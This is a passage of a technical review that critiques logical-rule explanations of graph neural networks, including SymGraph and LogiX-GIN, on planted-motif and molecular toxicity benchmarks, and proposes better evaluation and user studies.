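Geng and colleagues write the rule for class 1 as (house AND wheel) OR (house AND grid) OR (wheel AND grid), which would include graphs with all three motifs. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025), which introduces a post-hoc method called TreeX, defines class 1 more strictly as graphs with exactly two motifs and puts graphs with all three in class 0. Each clause must therefore also exclude the third motif, so the planted rule needs nine literals instead of six.

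SymGraph's tree seems to have learned the stricter version. Geng and colleagues identify *p*₂₈₈, *p*₁₁₀₄ and *p*₁₁₆₃ as houses, *p*₅₇₆, *p*₇₁₂ and *p*₈₂₄ as wheels, and *p*₅₉₄ and *p*₁₃₇₈ as grids. Under these identifications, the class 0 clause *p*₁₁₀₄ ∧ *p*₇₁₂ ∧ *p*₁₃₇₈ means "house, wheel and grid".

One motif needs several predicates because its nodes have different neighbourhoods. An edge to the background also changes the shape of a neighbourhood, and therefore its hash. The table applies the key to the three clauses printed for class 1, which come from a tree of depth 5.

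| Printed clause for class 1 | Translation with the key | Planted class |
|---|---|---:|
| *p*₁₁₀₄ ∧ ¬*p*₇₁₂ ∧ ¬*p*₁₂₀₂ ∧ ¬*p*₅₉₄ ∧ ¬*p*₃₇₈ | house, no wheel, no grid | 0 |
| ¬*p*₁₁₀₄ ∧ *p*₁₃₇₈ ∧ *p*₈₂₄ ∧ ¬*p*₂₈₈ ∧ ¬*p*₁₁₆₃ | grid and wheel, no house | 1 |
| ¬*p*₁₁₀₄ ∧ *p*₁₃₇₈ ∧ ¬*p*₈₂₄ ∧ *p*₁₁₆₃ ∧ ¬*p*₂₈₈ | house and grid, no wheel | 1 |

The second and third clauses agree with the planted rule. The first seems to contradict it, but the translation may be wrong. A graph without *p*₇₁₂ can still contain a wheel that satisfies *p*₈₂₄, so the absence of one predicate does not imply the absence of the motif. A builder can settle such cases by checking how often each predicate, and each group of predicates, coincides with the planted motif.

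The first clause also uses *p*₃₇₈ and *p*₁₂₀₂ to decide. Geng and colleagues identify both predicates as background noise and present this as evidence that SymGraph separates the motifs from the background. However, a clause for class 0 differs from the first only in requiring *p*₃₇₈ to be present. For graphs that meet the conditions the two clauses share, a piece of random background therefore determines the label, although the planted rule ignores the background.

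The printed lists are also incomplete. A graph with *p*₁₁₀₄ and *p*₇₁₂ but not *p*₁₃₇₈ satisfies no clause for either class, even though a decision tree labels every graph. Such a graph has a house and a wheel but no grid, and should be in class 1.

Geng and colleagues report that a tree of depth 10 recovers the exact rule, but they don't print the tree. A tree of that depth can have up to 1,024 leaves, so the reader needs to know its size and how they simplified it. An exact rule would score 100% on test graphs, but the tree in their accuracy table scores 97.5%, or about five errors in 200 graphs. Either that is a different tree or its rule is not exact.

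The reported radius of one hop is also hard to reconcile with the two "grid" predicates. No two neighbours of a grid node are joined to each other, so its one-hop neighbourhood is a star, like that of many background nodes. Either the predicates describe something less specific than a grid, or the figure comes from a run with a larger radius. The high predicate numbers suggest the latter.

On BA-2Motifs, SymGraph's rule for class 0 is a single predicate, *p*₃₄₅, which Geng and colleagues identify as the house. A one-hop neighbourhood cannot contain the whole house, because no node in the house is joined to all four others. At one hop, the predicate could therefore describe only part of the house, such as its triangular roof. The triangle is enough to distinguish a house from a ring of five nodes, so perfect accuracy does not show that the rule describes the whole house.

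Geng and colleagues say that GraphTrail could not recover comparable rules on either dataset. At least one other post-hoc method, TreeX, did recover rules for BAMultiShapes that match the planted combinations.

### Mistaking a tree for a house

Geng and colleagues say that LogiX-GIN can misidentify a tree as a house, an error they call "structural hallucination". The house is a square of four nodes with a roof node joined to the two upper corners. A two-layer formula could describe the roof as "a node with exactly two neighbours, each with exactly three neighbours".

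A tree whose root has two children, each with two children of its own, has seven nodes and no cycles, yet its root satisfies the same formula. The formula counts each child's neighbours but cannot express that the two children are joined to each other.

If there are more layers, the tree just has to be larger. To build it, we start at the roof and copy the house outward, adding a new node whenever a path would return to one already used. The successive levels have 1, 2, 4, 6, 6 and 10 nodes, 29 in total. No formula with five nested quantifiers can distinguish the tree's root from the roof of the house.

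A graph-level rule may still separate the two graphs by counting nodes, so the confusion affects rules that only test for a node resembling a roof. LogiX-GIN reached 100% accuracy on both artificial datasets, so its formulas were good enough for those graphs. Planting such trees in class 1 of BA-2Motifs would test whether LogiX-GIN had learned anything more specific.

In a talk, Ragno acknowledges that LogiX-GIN's expressiveness is "limited to counting nodes in neighborhoods". The explanations can still be faithful, as Ragno and colleagues claim, because the formula can be exact even if the label "house" is wrong, as with the carbon ring in the BBBP rules. Geng and colleagues argue that people can supply such labels only when they already know the planted answer, which is a serious objection to using the labels as evidence that the model recovered the planted rule.

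### Toxic groups and carboxylic acids

For Mutagenicity, Geng and colleagues identify some SymGraph predicates as aromatic nitro groups, nitroso groups and three-membered rings containing an atom other than carbon. All three appear in the literature on toxicophores, substructures associated with toxicity. For BBBP, they present carboxylic acids, hemiacetals and branched polyols (molecules with several hydroxyl groups) as reasons for predicting that a compound does not cross into the brain.

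These findings are sensible, but a name can cover fewer structures than its predicate does, as with "aromatic nitro." Within two hops, the nitrogen in nitrobenzene has two oxygens and a carbon as neighbors, then two more carbons. The nitrogen in 2-nitropropene, which has no ring, has the same surroundings. Only bond types or richer atom features can distinguish them.

The explanation for carboxylic acids is also weaker than it looks. Geng and colleagues cite a study of a carrier that transports acidic drugs across the blood–brain barrier, but such a carrier would help acids cross. The association may still be real, but a more likely reason for it is that most carboxylic acids are negatively charged in blood, and charged molecules pass through cell membranes poorly.

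A larger problem is that Geng and colleagues do not explain how they chose their examples or report how many extracted predicates match no known group. The largest tree the search allows can use up to 47 predicates for Mutagenicity, so three recognisable ones would leave 44 unexplained. They also compare SymGraph's recognisable patterns with irrelevant or impossible ones from LogiX-GIN and GraphTrail, which is fair only if the same selection rule applies to all three.

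Palumbo and colleagues also print only one LogiX-Me rule for MUTAG, the bond-specific rule that accepts both nitro and nitroso groups. Both are known toxicophores, so a chemist who checks only whether the rule is plausible may not notice that it accepts more than nitro groups.

A builder can measure agreement with chemistry as follows:

1. Choose the list of known groups before looking at the rules.
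2. Export every predicate in the final classifier, with the class that each clause predicts.
3. Mix in predicates drawn at random from the vocabulary, and ask chemists to judge them all without knowing which are which.
4. Report how many predicates match a known group, how many known groups the rule misses, and how often the random predicates match.

The random predicates matter because common groups will appear in almost any vocabulary. Missed groups also matter. *NICE* (2026), which tests explanations of graph networks, treats both nitro and amine groups as the correct answer for Mutagenicity, but SymGraph's three named examples do not include an amine.

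### Translating predicates into SMARTS

Geng and colleagues present their predicates' similarity to SMARTS patterns as a practical advantage, because chemists can search a database with a SMARTS pattern. Their program reads the conditions on atoms and bonds and converts them with RDKit, a chemistry software library.

Conversion has to preserve the shape as well as the elements. In SMARTS, `#6`, `#7` and `#8` stand for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, `~` stands for any bond, and `D` gives the number of neighbours. Two of the groups could have these patterns:

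| Group | Pattern |
|---|---|
| nitro group on a carbon | `[#7;D3](~[#8])(~[#8])~[#6]` |
| nitroso group on a carbon | `[#7;D2](~[#8])~[#6]` |

Without `D2`, the second pattern would also match every nitro group on a carbon, because SMARTS allows extra neighbours unless the pattern excludes them. Even with `D2`, the pattern matches some groups where the nitrogen–oxygen bond is single, so a stricter version would specify a double bond.

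The paper compares the two notations feature by feature but gives no rate of successful conversion. A builder can test a converter by running each predicate and its SMARTS pattern on every molecule and counting the atoms where they disagree. This tests only the translation, since a valid SMARTS pattern can still describe a coincidence in the training data.

### Plausible rules and real shortcuts

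A rule's agreement with chemical knowledge does not show whether the classifier relies on a cause or on a marker of a family of molecules. Suppose most hemiacetals in a training set belong to one family of antibiotics that cannot enter the brain. A classifier may use the hemiacetal to recognise the family. Its rule would look reasonable to a chemist but fail on hemiacetals from other families.

The opposite mistake is to reject a rule because it looks wrong. Geng and colleagues dismiss benzene rings and generic nitrogen chains in LogiX-GIN's rules as irrelevant noise. If the network does use benzene rings, a rule that includes them correctly explains a questionable classifier, and removing them would hide the fault. Similarly, the odd-looking background predicates in SymGraph's tree for BAMultiShapes show what the tree learned.

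A planted answer tests an explanation only if the model learned the planted rule. A simple check is to alter the supposed cause and see whether the prediction changes. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) did this in *B-XAIC Dataset* by replacing the atoms responsible for each label with carbon. The network's F1 score against the original labels fell from 99.8% to 0% for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole, a pair of fused rings. For PAINS, a set of 480 patterns that cause false results in laboratory screens, it fell only from 94.0% to 39.6%, so the network could still identify many PAINS molecules from what remained.

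### Chemistry benchmarks with known explanations

B-XAIC is the most useful recent benchmark for this purpose. It contains 50,000 molecules from the ChEMBL database and seven yes-or-no tasks. Structural rules generate the labels, so the relevant atoms are known for every positive molecule. Proszewska and colleagues note that MUTAG's labels, by contrast, come from experiments and may depend on more than the nitro group.

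For molecules that contain the pattern, they measure how well an explanation ranks the relevant atoms above the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For molecules without the pattern, a good explanation should not single out any atom, so they measure the share of molecules where it singles out none. Many explainers find the pattern when it is present but also highlight atoms when it is absent. Saliency, which measures how sensitive the output is to each atom, scored 0.85 on the first test but only 0.51 on the second. PGMExplainer, which fits a probabilistic model, scored 0.76 and 0.98.

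In *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025) used B-XAIC to test SEAL, a self-explainable network that cuts a molecule into fragments and predicts by adding up one learned contribution per fragment. The table compares SEAL's ranking scores with those of Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method applied to GIN. The F1 scores come from Proszewska and colleagues and give both classes equal weight.

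| Task | Positive molecules (%) | GIN's F1 (%) | Integrated Gradients | SEAL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| contains boron | 2.2 | 99.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| contains phosphorus | 13.2 | 99.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| contains a halogen | 55.9 | 99.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| contains indole | 36.8 | 98.2 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| contains a PAINS pattern | 32.9 | 91.9 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| more than four rings | 30.1 | 99.5 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
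| ring with more than six atoms | 5.7 | 70.0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The ring-counting task shows why even these planted explanations need care. GIN cannot reliably recognise rings, yet it is almost perfect at counting them. A connected molecule satisfies

$$\text{rings}=\text{bonds}-\text{atoms}+1$$

so a network can get the right answer by adding up numbers of neighbours, without locating a single ring. Its much lower F1 for large rings, where this formula does not help, fits that explanation, although the small number of positive examples may also contribute. The benchmark expects an explanation to highlight the ring atoms. If GIN counts bonds and atoms instead, a faithful explanation could score badly. Proszewska and colleagues left the ring tasks out of their carbon-replacement test and acknowledge that they cannot guarantee which features the network uses.

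Neither paper tests SymGraph, LogiX-GIN, LogiX-Me, PL4XGL or GDLNN, and none of these systems appears to have a published B-XAIC score. Proszewska and colleagues include ProtGNN, a prototype network. The tasks would suit logical classifiers well. One GDL program can express "contains boron", but SymGraph would need a separate predicate for each neighbourhood shape in which boron occurs. For ring counting, SymGraph's one-hop counts include the numbers of neighbours used in the formula, but a decision tree would have to approximate the sum with many thresholds.

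Other datasets with known explanations deserve the same scrutiny. GIN reaches 100% accuracy on Mutagenicity in *NICE*, but 83.0% in the experiments by Geng and colleagues. The share of positive molecules also differs, so the two experiments probably use different selections of the data. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) warns that many standard benchmarks have trivial solutions or several equally valid explanations, and that findings from a few artificial datasets often do not hold for real graphs.

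### User studies

People have evaluated explanations of graph networks mostly by saying which ones they prefer. In *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021), 15 medicinal chemists at Bayer answered 24 questions, such as which atoms make a molecule poorly soluble. They compared coloured drawings in random order, without knowing which method produced each, and preferred those from networks with extra constraints on their internal values. The study generally excluded molecules with badly wrong predictions, so it could not test whether the drawings help chemists notice errors.

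Musiał and colleagues also measured plausibility in a user study and report that SEAL gave domain experts more intuitive and trustworthy explanations. In *GraphXAIN* (2024), participants rated explanations written as short narratives for qualities such as understandability and convincingness. Three quarters of the participants were academic machine-learning researchers and the rest worked in industry. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) reports only informal conversations, in which chemists preferred an explanation that removed the whole nitro group.

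None of these studies tests logical rules from SymGraph, the LogiX systems or the GDL systems. A suitable study would give chemists a rule and a set of new molecules, and ask them to predict the classifier's answers. Half of the chemists could receive the same molecules without the rule, to measure how much the rule helps. The researchers could also train one classifier on data with a planted shortcut, such as a harmless chemical group that occurs only in the toxic molecules, and count how many chemists find the shortcut by reading the rule.
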